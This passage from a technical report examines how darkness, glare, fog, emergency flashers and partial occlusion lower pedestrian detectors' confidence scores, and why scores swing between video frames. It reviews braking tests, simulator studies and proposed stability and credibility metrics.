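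The compression to 256 levels, called tone mapping, comes last. If its curve gives more levels to the bright sky than to the shade, a shaded edge that was present in the raw data can disappear before the network processes the image.

### What each condition does to the image

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists underexposure, noise, less accurate colour and motion blur as problems caused by darkness. Low-beam headlights add another problem because they point downwards and light a pedestrian's legs better than the chest and head.

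A low sun saturates the pixels around it. Some of its light also scatters inside the lens and off dust or scratches on the windscreen, which brightens the rest of the image. If a dark coat has a brightness of 10 and the pavement 30, scattered light that adds 100 to both raises them to 110 and 130. The pavement was three times as bright as the coat and is now 18% brighter.

Oncoming headlights have the same effect at night, when the long exposure makes saturation worse. A person beside the headlights may disappear in the glare, while someone who walks in front of them becomes a black silhouette with a clear outline but no detail. The glare can appear and fade within a second or two as the other car passes.

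When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera's first images outside are too bright because automatic exposure sets each image according to the brightness of earlier ones. If the correction takes ten frames at 20 frames per second, a car travelling at 80 km/h covers 11 m before the exposure is right.

Raindrops on the windscreen bend the light and blur patches of the image. A blurred patch may cover a distant pedestrian in one frame and be gone after the next wiper sweep. Wet asphalt also reflects headlights and shop windows, which adds bright streaks around people's feet.

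Fog scatters light out of the line of sight and scatters daylight into it, so contrast falls with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance in metres and β describes the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility, or 0.03 for a visibility of 100 m. In that fog, 46% of the contrast is left at 25.8 m, the dry stopping distance from 30 mph, and 22% at 50.7 m, the pessimistic wet stopping distance. On a linear brightness scale, a coat that differs from the wall behind it by 40 levels in clear air would differ by 18 levels at the shorter distance and 9 at the longer one. The formula assumes even fog in daylight. At night, the car's own headlights scatter back into the lens and reduce the contrast further.

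In mostly simulated tests with stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun affected detectors more than the other conditions they tried.

### A score that swings with a flashing light

Emergency lights can make a detector's confidence score swing over time, although this was measured on a car rather than a pedestrian. *PaniCar*, a 2025 study by Feldman, Shams and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu, tested the effect on a white Honda Civic. The team filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, switched on red and blue emergency lights on the Civic halfway through, and ran four publicly available detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they swung up and down and fell below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with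 the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

In a recording from a dashboard camera, the scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, but only while the flasher was on. Feldman and colleagues measured the same frequency when they pointed a light sensor at the flasher in the laboratory. Each flash adds stray light and changes the mix of tones on the car's body, which changes the score. One cycle lasts about 0.77 s, or 18 frames on the dashboard camera, and a vehicle at 30 mph covers 10 m in that time.

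The size of the swing depended on the flasher. Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the car was at least 0.9 in 90% of frames with a blue flasher, but fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue one.

Darkness made the confidence score swing more widely when a car's emergency lights were on. Feldman and colleagues used a phone to film a grey Ford Fiesta from 5 m away, making ten recordings 15 minutes apart as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in complete darkness. The reported brightest level, 160,000 lux, is doubtful because it exceeds direct midday sun, but the direction of the effect is plausible. With the emergency lights off, the score stayed high at every light level, so darkness alone had little effect on detecting a large car at close range.

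In the dark, longer exposures widened the swing. Higher gain narrowed it, perhaps by brightening the parts of the car that the flashes did not reach. Changing the frame rate between 24 and 120 frames per second made no difference.

These detectors were general-purpose networks trained on COCO, not the software in any of the cars. Feldman and colleagues wanted to explain why Teslas had crashed into parked emergency vehicles, but without access to Tesla's detector they could only offer a possible cause. A police officer standing beside the flashing car would be in the same stray light and much smaller in the image, so a similar or larger swing is plausible, though they did not measure it.

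Their remedy, called Caracetamol, runs two detectors on each frame. One network first removes the flare from the image. A copy of the detector, trained further on night images with artificial flashes, then processes the cleaned version, while the original detector processes the untouched frame. A last step merges the two sets of detections, so that the system keeps everything the original detector found. Feldman and colleagues tested the cleaning step and the retrained copy on videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube:

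| Detector | Mean score, before and after | Lowest score, before and after | Share of scores above 0.8, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 23% → 21% |

YOLOv3's scores became much steadier, but fewer of them were very high, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would lose detections. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the improvement came from the additional training, which raised the mean score to 0.80 without any flare removal. Existing flare-removal programs left Faster R-CNN's mean at 0.59 or lower, which was no improvement, and most of them took over 40 milliseconds per image, compared with about 5 for the new one. All the reported measures cover only the scores for cars and leave out false positives, and a network that scored everything higher would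 do better on most of them.

### Pedestrians in the dark

About 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night. Tests of complete cars show how darkness affects pedestrian detection on a real road. However, they record warnings and braking, not confidence scores, and many of the systems use radar as well as a camera.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests in which four cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. Each car made five runs per condition, with the dummy in ordinary clothing and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The warning distances below are averages for ordinary clothing and leave out runs without a warning.

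| Car | Warning distance by day | Warning distance at night | Collisions avoided at night, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided at night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 22.0 m | 22.3 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 25.2 m | 25.5 m | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 18.5 m | 10.8 m | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 18.0 m | 9.5 m | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

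Darkness did not visibly change when the Camry and the Tesla gave warnings. The Accord warned 8.5 m later in the dark, or about three quarters of a second at the test speed, and gave no warning in two of its five runs. When the pedestrian wore ordinary clothing, the four cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions at night, while the 2019 versions of the same models had avoided none of 16.

The Accord's clothing result looks alarming but may be due to chance. The car gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs, but five is a small number. If the clothing had no effect, all three of the Accord's night-time responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Malibu's improvement could also easily be due to chance.

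An earlier test makes the concern more credible. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy in four outfits. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing, and 20 lux is the level that US federal guidance recommends. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published the average speed reductions in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). With low beams, two of the cars slowed as follows:

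| Car and road lighting | Black | Black with reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern similar to the one on road workers' clothing. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, which shows that a car can brake for a pedestrian wearing the strips. The CR-V had earned the second-best grade in the institute's own night test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, so a good result with one outfit is evidently a poor guide to results with another.

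Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the systems, but the test can't show how. The strips may reflect so much light from the headlights that they saturate in the camera's image while the black cloth between them stays dark, leaving a set of bright lines instead of a body. AAA's daytime runs fit this explanation, since the same kind of clothing did no harm when the headlights were not the main source of light. Brighter road lighting also helped less reliably than high beams. High beams increased the speed reduction for black clothing from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5, whereas the CR-V slowed less for white clothing under 20 lux of road lighting than under 10.

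### Why darkness and occlusion compound

When a car hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector has fewer features to use, and poor light can remove some of those that remain. It can also obscure the edge between the person and the car, which marks where the visible part of the body ends. A blue coat stands out against a white bonnet in daylight, but at night both may look nearly black and merge into one dark shape.

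The sigmoid curve alone would make the combined drop in score larger than the sum of the separate drops from darkness and occlusion. Suppose a pedestrian has a logit of 3, and darkness and occlusion each subtract 1.5. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.82 with either one and to 0.50 with both.

Few measurements combine partial occlusion with poor light, glare or bad weather. Henriksson and colleagues' greyscale test combined occlusion with a loss of colour, but did not reduce the light. Vassilev and colleagues report that detection gets worse when bad weather and occlusion coincide, but this result is again for stop signs rather than pedestrians. The AAA and IIHS tests used a dummy that crossed in full view.

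Headlights probably also light partly hidden pedestrians less well than fully visible ones. Low beams light the legs best, but a parked car usually hides the legs, so the visible part of the person is often the darkest. Partly hidden people may also be farther away. In Onyenweaku and colleagues' KITTI images, pedestrians with some occlusion were 16.9 m from the camera on average, and fully visible ones were 13.2 m away. Headlamp light weakens with the square of the distance, so a person at 16.9 m receives about 39% less of it than a person at 13.2 m. How much this lowers a confidence score is an open question.

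### What a better camera can repair

High dynamic range cameras combine a short and a long exposure, or pixels of different sensitivity, so that a sunlit road and a shaded doorway both keep their detail. If the camera takes the exposures one after the other, a moving leg can appear in two places. Stray light is harder to correct. Software can estimate how much of it reached each pixel and subtract that amount, but the random noise from the stray light stays in the image.

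Better exposure control can shorten the delay at tunnel exits and cap the exposure time to limit blur. Both work best when there is enough light, which the car can sometimes provide. *ICanC* (2025) describes a system that switches on an extra lamp when it classifies an object in the dark as dangerous. In physical tests with pedestrians, it recognised 73% of the dangerous cases, and 57% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are rough estimates because they appear to come from 35 cases, including 11 dangerous ones, of which the system missed 3.

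Training on dark images helps too, but annotators have trouble labelling people they can barely see. One solution is to also record each scene with a thermal camera, use a detector to find the people in the thermal image, and transfer the labels to the ordinary one. In *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026), the best network trained this way beat its own baseline by 41.7% on mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the strongest other baseline by 38.2%. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that some transferred labels mark people who left no usable trace in the ordinary image. These labels are correct, but the network can't learn from them, and they may even make it worse.

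A thermal camera on the vehicle avoids this problem because it records the heat that people give off and needs no visible light. *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (2024) surveys detectors that combine thermal and ordinary images. People are harder to pick out in a thermal image when the background is as warm as they are, for example on a summer road. Metal and window glass also block body heat, so a pedestrian's legs stay hidden behind a parked car. To recover them, a system needs a view from another position or frames recorded before the car blocked the view.

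## Why the score jumps between frames

A detector gives the same image the same score every time, so if a pedestrian's confidence score drops from one frame to the next, the two images must differ, even if someone watching the video can't see how. Sometimes the cause is obvious, such as a parked van hiding more of the person. At other times the person has moved only a pixel or two, or the camera has adjusted its exposure. The detector can turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output because it picks one box from many candidates and discards everything below a threshold.

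### How fast a person comes into view

Suppose a person 0.5 m wide walks out from behind a parked van at 1.5 m/s. They are fully visible after 0.33 s, or 10 frames at 30 frames per second, during which a car approaching at 30 mph travels 4.5 m. Each frame reveals another 5 cm, a tenth of the person's width. The first frame may show only a sleeve, and the fifth may show half the body. Because the sigmoid curve is steepest in the middle, most of the rise in score can happen within three or four of these frames.

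The score can also fall and recover in the same time. If two people of this width cross the road in opposite directions, each at 1.5 m/s, one hides at least part of the other for 0.33 s. Halfway through, the person in front briefly hides nearly all of the person behind.

From a distance, the car's own movement changes the view more slowly than the pedestrian's walking does. If a parked car's far corner is 20 m ahead of the camera and 2 m to the side, and someone is half hidden 5 m beyond the corner, driving towards them at 30 mph uncovers about 1 cm of the person per frame. When the corner is only 10 m ahead, each frame uncovers nearly 5 cm, as much as the walking pedestrian uncovers.

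### Differences that people can't see

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), Paul, Rao and colleagues pointed a network camera at model cars and people that never moved, then counted how many of them YOLOv5 detected in each frame. The count changed by up to 17.4% of the true number between consecutive frames. Taking images straight from the camera, without video compression, reduced the largest change to 13.0%. Lighting the scene with a lamp that didn't flicker brought it down to 8.7%. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with a scene of 23 objects. If that is the number, the count still changed by as many as two objects between frames.

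Paul and colleagues attribute the rest to the camera's automatic settings. The camera continually adjusts its exposure and gain to make the video pleasant to watch, which slightly alters the pixel values. Random photon noise also makes every exposure different and may explain part of the variation. The size of the effect varied with the equipment. With YOLOv5, the largest change was 13.1% on one further camera and 4.4% on another. With a different detector, EfficientDet, it was 13.0%. A camera built for driving may control its exposure differently, so these percentages don't apply to cars, but they show that a detection can vanish when nothing in the scene has moved.

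On a road, things do move. With the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, someone crossing at 1.5 m/s and 20 m away shifts by about 2.5 pixels per frame. This matters because a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps on the way from image to score. One common method, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small group of neighbours. Take a row of eight filter responses in which 1 stands for a leg and 0 for background, and keep the larger value of each pair:

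0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 → 0 1 0 1

0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 → 1 1 1 1

The second row is the first one shifted by one pixel. That shift changes the output from two legs with a gap between them to one wide block. Engineers usually blur a sound recording or photograph before reducing its resolution, which limits this kind of error, but many networks omit that step.

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how one-pixel shifts affect complete detectors. They placed each image from the COCO validation set on a black background in four positions, no more than one pixel apart horizontally or vertically. They then searched for the combinations of positions that gave the best and worst overall results.

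| Detector | mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5, unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.567 | 0.539 | 0.590 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| CenterNet | 0.530 | 0.492 | 0.573 |

For Faster R-CNN, a one-pixel shift makes a difference of up to 0.064 in mAP, which is as large as the gap between some competing detectors. This figure comes from searching for the extremes, so it overstates the effect of a random shift. The unshifted result lies roughly halfway between those extremes. The test also used mAP, so it did not measure confidence scores directly. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) found that moving a model's finished boxes by one pixel, without changing their scores, lowered its mAP by 8.4%. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from boxes that fit slightly worse, although a lenient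 IoU limit of 0.5 should keep this part small.

Blurring the feature maps before shrinking them reduced the range for Faster R-CNN from 0.064 to 0.046. Manfredi and Wang report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, from 0.051 to 0.034, but the best and worst values they give for the blurred version are 0.072 apart, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Running CenterNet on all four shifted copies and merging the results raised its mAP from 0.530 to 0.552 but took four times the computation. None of their remedies removed the sensitivity to shifts.

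Real video combines small movements, noise and exposure changes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues took 1,109 frames from video clips and up to 20 neighbouring frames within about 0.3 s of each. Human reviewers removed neighbours that looked clearly different because of motion, blur or a new background. The team then tested detectors on the original frames and on the worst remaining neighbour of each. The mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN fell from 0.628 to 0.488. When they ignored categories and scored only the boxes, it fell from 0.766 to 0.642, so the boxes got worse as well as the labels.

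Results on the worst of 20 neighbouring frames suggest that a detector with good average results will often have a bad frame within a third of a second, but they are a poor guide to a typical frame. The clips showed general subjects such as foxes, aeroplanes and motorcycles, and the detectors are now old, so the size of the effect on pedestrians in a modern system is unknown.

### When another box takes over

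Many detectors start from a fixed set of reference boxes, called anchors, which cover the image in several sizes and proportions. The network scores each anchor and adjusts its edges to fit the object. As a pedestrian comes closer, a larger anchor eventually fits better than the one the detector has been using. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found that the score can dip during this switch.

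Researchers took a frame in which the detector SSD had briefly lost an object and rescaled it in steps of about 2%. In the smaller versions, a small anchor gave the object a high score, and in the larger versions, a large anchor did. Near the original size, both scores were low. The same happened when they moved the image sideways and the object passed from one anchor position to the next.

The dip probably comes from how SSD labels anchors during training. An anchor that overlaps a labelled person with an IoU of 0.501 counts as a person, while one with an IoU of 0.499 counts as background. A person whose size falls between two anchors may overlap both with an IoU near 0.5, so the network trains on nearly identical boxes with opposite labels. Hosoya and colleagues replaced the sharp cutoff with a weight that rises gradually between IoUs of 0.4 and 0.6. Under their formula, an anchor with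 an IoU of 0.49 gets a weight of about 0.33 and one with 0.51 gets 0.67, instead of 0 and 1. They report that this prevented most of the losses at handovers without reducing the detector's overall accuracy.

Researchers ran two detectors, SSD and M2Det, on 73 videos with about 8,000 frames to measure how often a detector momentarily loses an object. They counted a miss when the score was at least 0.5 in the frames before and after, but below 0.6 in the frame between them and at least 10% lower than in the frame before. This happened in a few percent of frames. About 60 to 70% of the misses had a visible cause such as motion blur, occlusion or a cluttered background, and handovers between anchors explained another 20 to 30%. In one example, the detector lost a cyclist for a single frame with no visible cause.

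Under this definition, a dip from 0.62 to 0.55 counts as a miss, even though a detection threshold of 0.5 would keep the detection. A pedestrian hidden behind a van for five frames doesn't count, because the score has to recover in the next frame. Occlusion therefore probably causes a larger share of all lost detections than these figures suggest. CenterNet, one of the newer detectors without anchors, was the most sensitive to shifts in Manfredi and Wang's test, so having no anchors doesn't make a detector steady.

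A detector can also draw two different boxes for a partly hidden pedestrian, one around the visible part and one around the whole body. Suppose a man stands behind a car bonnet, with a full-body box 40 pixels wide and 100 high and a visible part 60 pixels high. The two boxes score 0.60 and 0.61. Their IoU is 0.6, so non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring one. A change of 0.02 in either score can reverse the order. The reported confidence then hardly changes, but the box becomes 40 pixels taller or shorter. With Dollár and colleagues' camera, a person 100 pixels high is about 18 m away and a person 60 pixels high is 30 m away. Software that estimates distance from box height would place the man 12 m farther away in one frame than in the next.

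*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) gives the example of two detectors that follow the same pedestrian and have the same mAP. One detector's boxes always cut off the feet but otherwise stay centred on the person, while the other's jump around and enclose different parts of the body. The first is more useful to a driver-assistance system, which may estimate the time to a collision from how fast a box grows. At 18 m and 30 mph, the box around a standing person grows by only about 2.5 pixels per frame, so a few pixels of jitter can spoil the estimate.

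Non-maximum suppression can also delete a different person. If two pedestrians have boxes of 40 by 100 pixels at the same height in the image and one is x pixels to the side of the other, the boxes have an IoU of

(40 − x) / (40 + x)

At 14 pixels apart, the IoU is 0.48 and the detector keeps both boxes. At 13 pixels it is 0.51, and the person with the lower score disappears from the output, even if that score is 0.85. Two people who walk past each other at a combined 3 m/s, 18 m from the camera, stay this close for about 0.16 s, or five frames. If one overtakes the other at a relative speed of 0.3 m/s, the loss lasts 1.6 s. The person who disappears may change during that time, because the detector keeps the box with the higher score in each frame.

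Zhang and Wang tested a gentler version, which averages the overlapping boxes, weighted by their scores, instead of keeping only the best one. It made detections more accurate and steadier in their videos, with almost no extra computation. It should help with boxes that jump between a visible torso and a full body. But it still merges two overlapping people into one box, so it can't recover the missing person.

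### From a small dip to a lost pedestrian

The last cause is the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 removes a pedestrian from the output, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on low-energy video detection, calls it "detector flicker" when a visible object's score briefly falls below the threshold, and lists partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur and changes in size as causes. *COVTrack++* (2026), a paper on tracking, shows objects that look nearly the same in successive frames but keep crossing the threshold, which fragments their tracks.

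How often a detection flickers depends heavily on how far the pedestrian's average score is from the threshold. Suppose a pedestrian's score varies randomly around an average of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would then discard the detection in about 34% of frames. If another pedestrian's score varied by the same amount around 0.62, the threshold would discard less than 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would help the first pedestrian, but detections of people who score around 0.42 would then flicker.

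The calculation assumes that each frame is independent of the last, which is too optimistic. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that whatever makes an object hard to detect, such as its position or surroundings, usually lasts for several frames. In an example from KITTI, the detector had followed a vehicle for some time, lost it for three time steps in a row and then found it again. That detector used lidar (laser measurements) instead of camera images, but a van that hides a pedestrian from a camera also stays in the way for more than one frame. Consecutive losses are more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones, because the tracker has to estimate the person's position for longer without a new detection.

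*Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) describes a test of YOLO, an early detection network, on one image per second from a fixed camera at a street café. Exactly one person was in view for about 12 seconds, but YOLO's count varied between zero, one and two. One image per second is too slow to show how long YOLO missed the person each time.

### Measuring how steady a detector is

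Because mAP treats each image separately, it doesn't change if someone shuffles the frames of a video. Zhang and Wang proposed three measures that do depend on the order. The simplest, fragment error, is the share of possible switches between detected and missed that actually occur:

fragment error = f / (t − 1)

Here t is the number of frames in which a person appears and f is the number of switches. A video's score is the average over all the people in it. If a detector follows a pedestrian for 30 frames but loses them in frames 12 to 14, it switches twice, and the error is 2/29, or 0.07. If it finds them in every second frame, the error is 1. The error is 0 both for a pedestrian the detector always finds and for one it never finds, so fragment error means little without the share of missed people.

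The two other measures track how much the box's errors vary. One is the standard deviation of the distance between the detected and labelled centres, relative to the size of the labelled box. The other is the standard deviation of the error in the box's size and proportions. Both ignore constant errors, so a detector that always cuts off the feet by the same proportion gets a perfect result. In tests on street videos of pedestrians and on the cars in KITTI, accuracy and steadiness were only weakly related, so the detector with the best mAP isn't necessarily the steadiest.

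Fragment error misses changes in score that don't cross the threshold. *PTC-IoU* (2026), a method for judging detections without labels, uses the scores themselves. It matches the boxes in two successive frames, takes the lower score of each matched pair and adds these up to get the shared confidence, C. With S₁ and S₂ as the sums of all the scores in the first and second frame,

persistence = C / (S₁ + S₂ − C)

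If a car scores 0.9 in both frames and a pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the shared confidence is 1.2, the sums are 1.7 and 1.2, and persistence is 0.71. If the detector loses the pedestrian, persistence falls to 0.53. It would fall by the same amount if the pedestrian had walked out of the picture. In a street with 20 confident detections, a sharp drop in one pedestrian's score would barely affect persistence.

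*Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) also works without labels. It joins detections into tracks, counts the gaps in them and looks for rapid jitter in the position and size of the boxes, assuming that real objects move smoothly. It leaves out anyone the detector never finds, since that person has no track.

### Five detectors and a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues' study is one of the few to track how the confidence score changes during an approach, in this case to a stop sign. They used five detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) and averaged the five scores at each distance from the sign.

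Under their safety rule, the mean score must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance, which they set at 25.55 m for 30 mph on a dry road. From then on, the mean should keep rising as the car gets closer, or at least stay above 0.75. This second requirement, a form of temporal consistency, is meant to prevent a brief loss of confidence from interrupting braking.

Most of the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first set combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four scene arrangements, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The sign was in full view in one arrangement, and a parked ambulance hid a smaller or larger part of it in two others. The fourth, labelled high occlusion, had a fire engine behind the sign, which makes the sign harder to pick out but doesn't hide it, so the four arrangements aren't a scale from visible to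 hidden. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added heavier weather, trees, bushes and signs with altered colours and textures.

With a clear view in good weather, the mean score passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and stayed there. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failures in detail:

| Experiment | Conditions | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance from which it stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
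| 117 | clear weather, ambulance | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| 325 | rain at night, ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| 330 | rain by day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | cloud, rain and fog at night, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| 438 | clear weather, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| 690 | low sun, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
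| 842 | fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In experiment 117, the ambulance alone delayed a confident detection until the car was about 13.5 m from the sign. A car at 30 mph travels about that far before its brakes act, so it would reach the sign just as it began to slow down. In the three other ambulance experiments, rain, fog and darkness reduced the detection distance by only another metre or two, so the occlusion caused most of the delay, at least in these examples.

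In Experiment 325, the mean score rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and then recovered, reaching 0.75 about a metre later. At 30 mph, the fall took 0.22 s. Vassilev and colleagues call this a violation of temporal consistency, but the second part of their rule did not yet apply because the mean had not reached 0.75 before it fell. The more serious failure was that the mean reached 0.75 far too late. Experiment 156 is a clearer case of instability because the mean passed 0.75 at 19.55 m and then dropped below it again, although by then the car was already inside its stopping distance.

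Swings also occurred without occlusion. In experiment 438, in bright, clear weather, the mean score for an altered sign fell from 0.65 to 0.15 over 3 m of driving. It then rose to 0.70, fell to 0.42 and settled at a high value about 8 m from the sign. The five detectors largely agreed during the first drop, so averaging their scores did not help.

### Two drives on a real road

The team also drove a test vehicle towards a real stop sign while a person stood partly in front of it. A human driver stayed in control, and the detectors only processed the camera images. In the first drive, at 10 mph, the mean score rose above 0.75 about 28 m from the sign and stayed high until the car was 12 m away. Near 10 m it dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15. It was above 0.75 again at about 7 m, shortly before the stopping distance of 6 m. The driver had slowed from 10 mph to around 5 mph during the approach,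 so the car took between 0.7 and 1.3 s to cover the 3 m between the drop and the recovery.

This is the closest the study comes to the swing a partly hidden pedestrian might cause. It clearly breaks the second part of the rule, since the score was already high and the car was still farther away than its stopping distance. The paper doesn't identify the cause. A plausible explanation is that the person covered a different part of the sign as the camera moved, because a small change in the line of sight matters more at close range.

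In the second drive, at 25 mph, the mean score stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. It passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. While the mean was near zero, the standard deviation of the five scores was also close to zero, because all the detectors gave low scores for a sign.

### What the mean score adds to the swing

Some of the jumps come from the cut-off that Vassilev and colleagues apply to individual scores, which turns anything below 0.20 into zero. Suppose the five detectors give the sign 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.22, for a mean of 0.784. If the last score drops to 0.18, it counts as zero and the mean falls to 0.740, below the 0.75 threshold. Without the cut-off, the mean would have been 0.776, and the sign would have passed.

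Reaching the 0.75 threshold also takes more agreement among the five detectors than it seems to. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average of almost 0.94. If two miss it, the mean can't exceed 0.60, however confident the remaining three are. Each detector that starts to recognise the sign can add up to 0.20 to the mean at once, which probably explains why the mean rose in sudden steps as the car approached in experiment 330.

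The five detectors aren't very independent. They all trained on the same images, the two versions of DETR differ mainly in the network that extracts the features, and YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 are closely related. They are therefore more likely to fail together, as they did in the 25 mph drive.

CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera stays sharp at speeds where a real one would blur. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the real drives as qualitative support. Two drives can show that a collapse happens outside a simulator, but not how often. The simulated failures are also selected examples, and many other scenarios went smoothly.

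The biggest difference between the study and the situation in this report is that the study's target was a stop sign rather than a pedestrian. Half of a stop sign is enough to predict the other half, whereas a pedestrian changes posture with every step and may be harder to recognise from a part. However, COCO contains far more people than stop signs, which should make the detectors better at finding people. In the real drives, a person was the obstacle and the sign was the harder target. A published image from the slower drive shows a box with a confidence score around that person. The study is good evidence that confidence can collapse and recover during an approach, but its distances and scores should not be applied to pedestrians.

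### Following one pedestrian

Frame-by-frame studies of real pedestrians are harder to find, and they mostly record whether a detector found the person, not how the score changed. For example, in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) ran the detector RetinaNet on Argoverse, a dataset of drives through American cities. They selected 142 pedestrians whose possible paths crossed the car's and calculated the time to collision for each frame, meaning the time left before the two could meet.

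RetinaNet first detected one of these pedestrians 2.5 s before a possible collision and lost them at about 2.25 s. A car at 30 mph covers about 30 m in 2.25 s, only slightly more than the dry stopping distance of 25.8 m. A planner that reacted at once to the first detection would have had about a quarter of a second of evidence before RetinaNet lost the pedestrian.

Lyssenko and colleagues noticed that the typical optical flow inside a pedestrian's box jumped around the time the detector lost that pedestrian, perhaps because something had moved in front of the person. Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel between two successive images, and inside the box it normally changes gradually as the car approaches. They based a credibility score called c-flow on this observation. The score should be near 1 for a correct detection and near 0 for a pedestrian whom the detector has wrongly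 lost.

To compute it, they take the median horizontal flow inside the box over the current and the previous five frames and fit a straight line through the values. The deviations from the line add up to an error ε. They also measure how much the diagonal of the box has grown since the last frame, Δd, because a larger box changes the flow too. The credibility score is

c-flow = sigmoid(Δd / ε)

The published description has two gaps. The deviations from an ordinary fitted line add up to zero, so ε presumably uses their absolute values. The paper also doesn't explain how it normalises the two quantities. Unless the normalisation allows negative values, a very large ε would push the result towards 0.5 instead of 0.

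In the reported results, c-flow with a limit of 0.1 flagged 88% of the missed detections in the last two seconds before a possible collision and no more than 1% of the correct ones. With the limit raised to 0.3, it flagged all the misses in the last second and 94% of those in the second before it, along with up to 2% of correct detections. The method worked less well when the collision was farther off, partly because distant pedestrians cover few pixels and seem to move very little.

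These tests used the labelled position of each undetected pedestrian, which a car on the road wouldn't have. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore estimated where the missing box should be. They extended the path of its upper left corner, which a parked car on the right is least likely to hide, and kept the size of the last detected box. Credibility scores from the estimated boxes correlated closely with the original scores (0.83) and identified about 97% of the same misses.

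A low c-flow doesn't always mean that the detector has lost someone. Among 35 correct detections with low values, 14 had badly fitting boxes, 12 showed distant people and 9 showed people who were partly hidden. This may not be much of a drawback for a car, since these detections also deserve caution. The detector was weak, with an mAP of about 0.35 for pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and a better one might make subtler mistakes that are harder to detect from the flow. The method also needs at least two detections in the previous five frames to estimate where the missing box should be, so it can't warn about a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van and hasn't yet been detected.

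## Whether the score can be trusted as a probability

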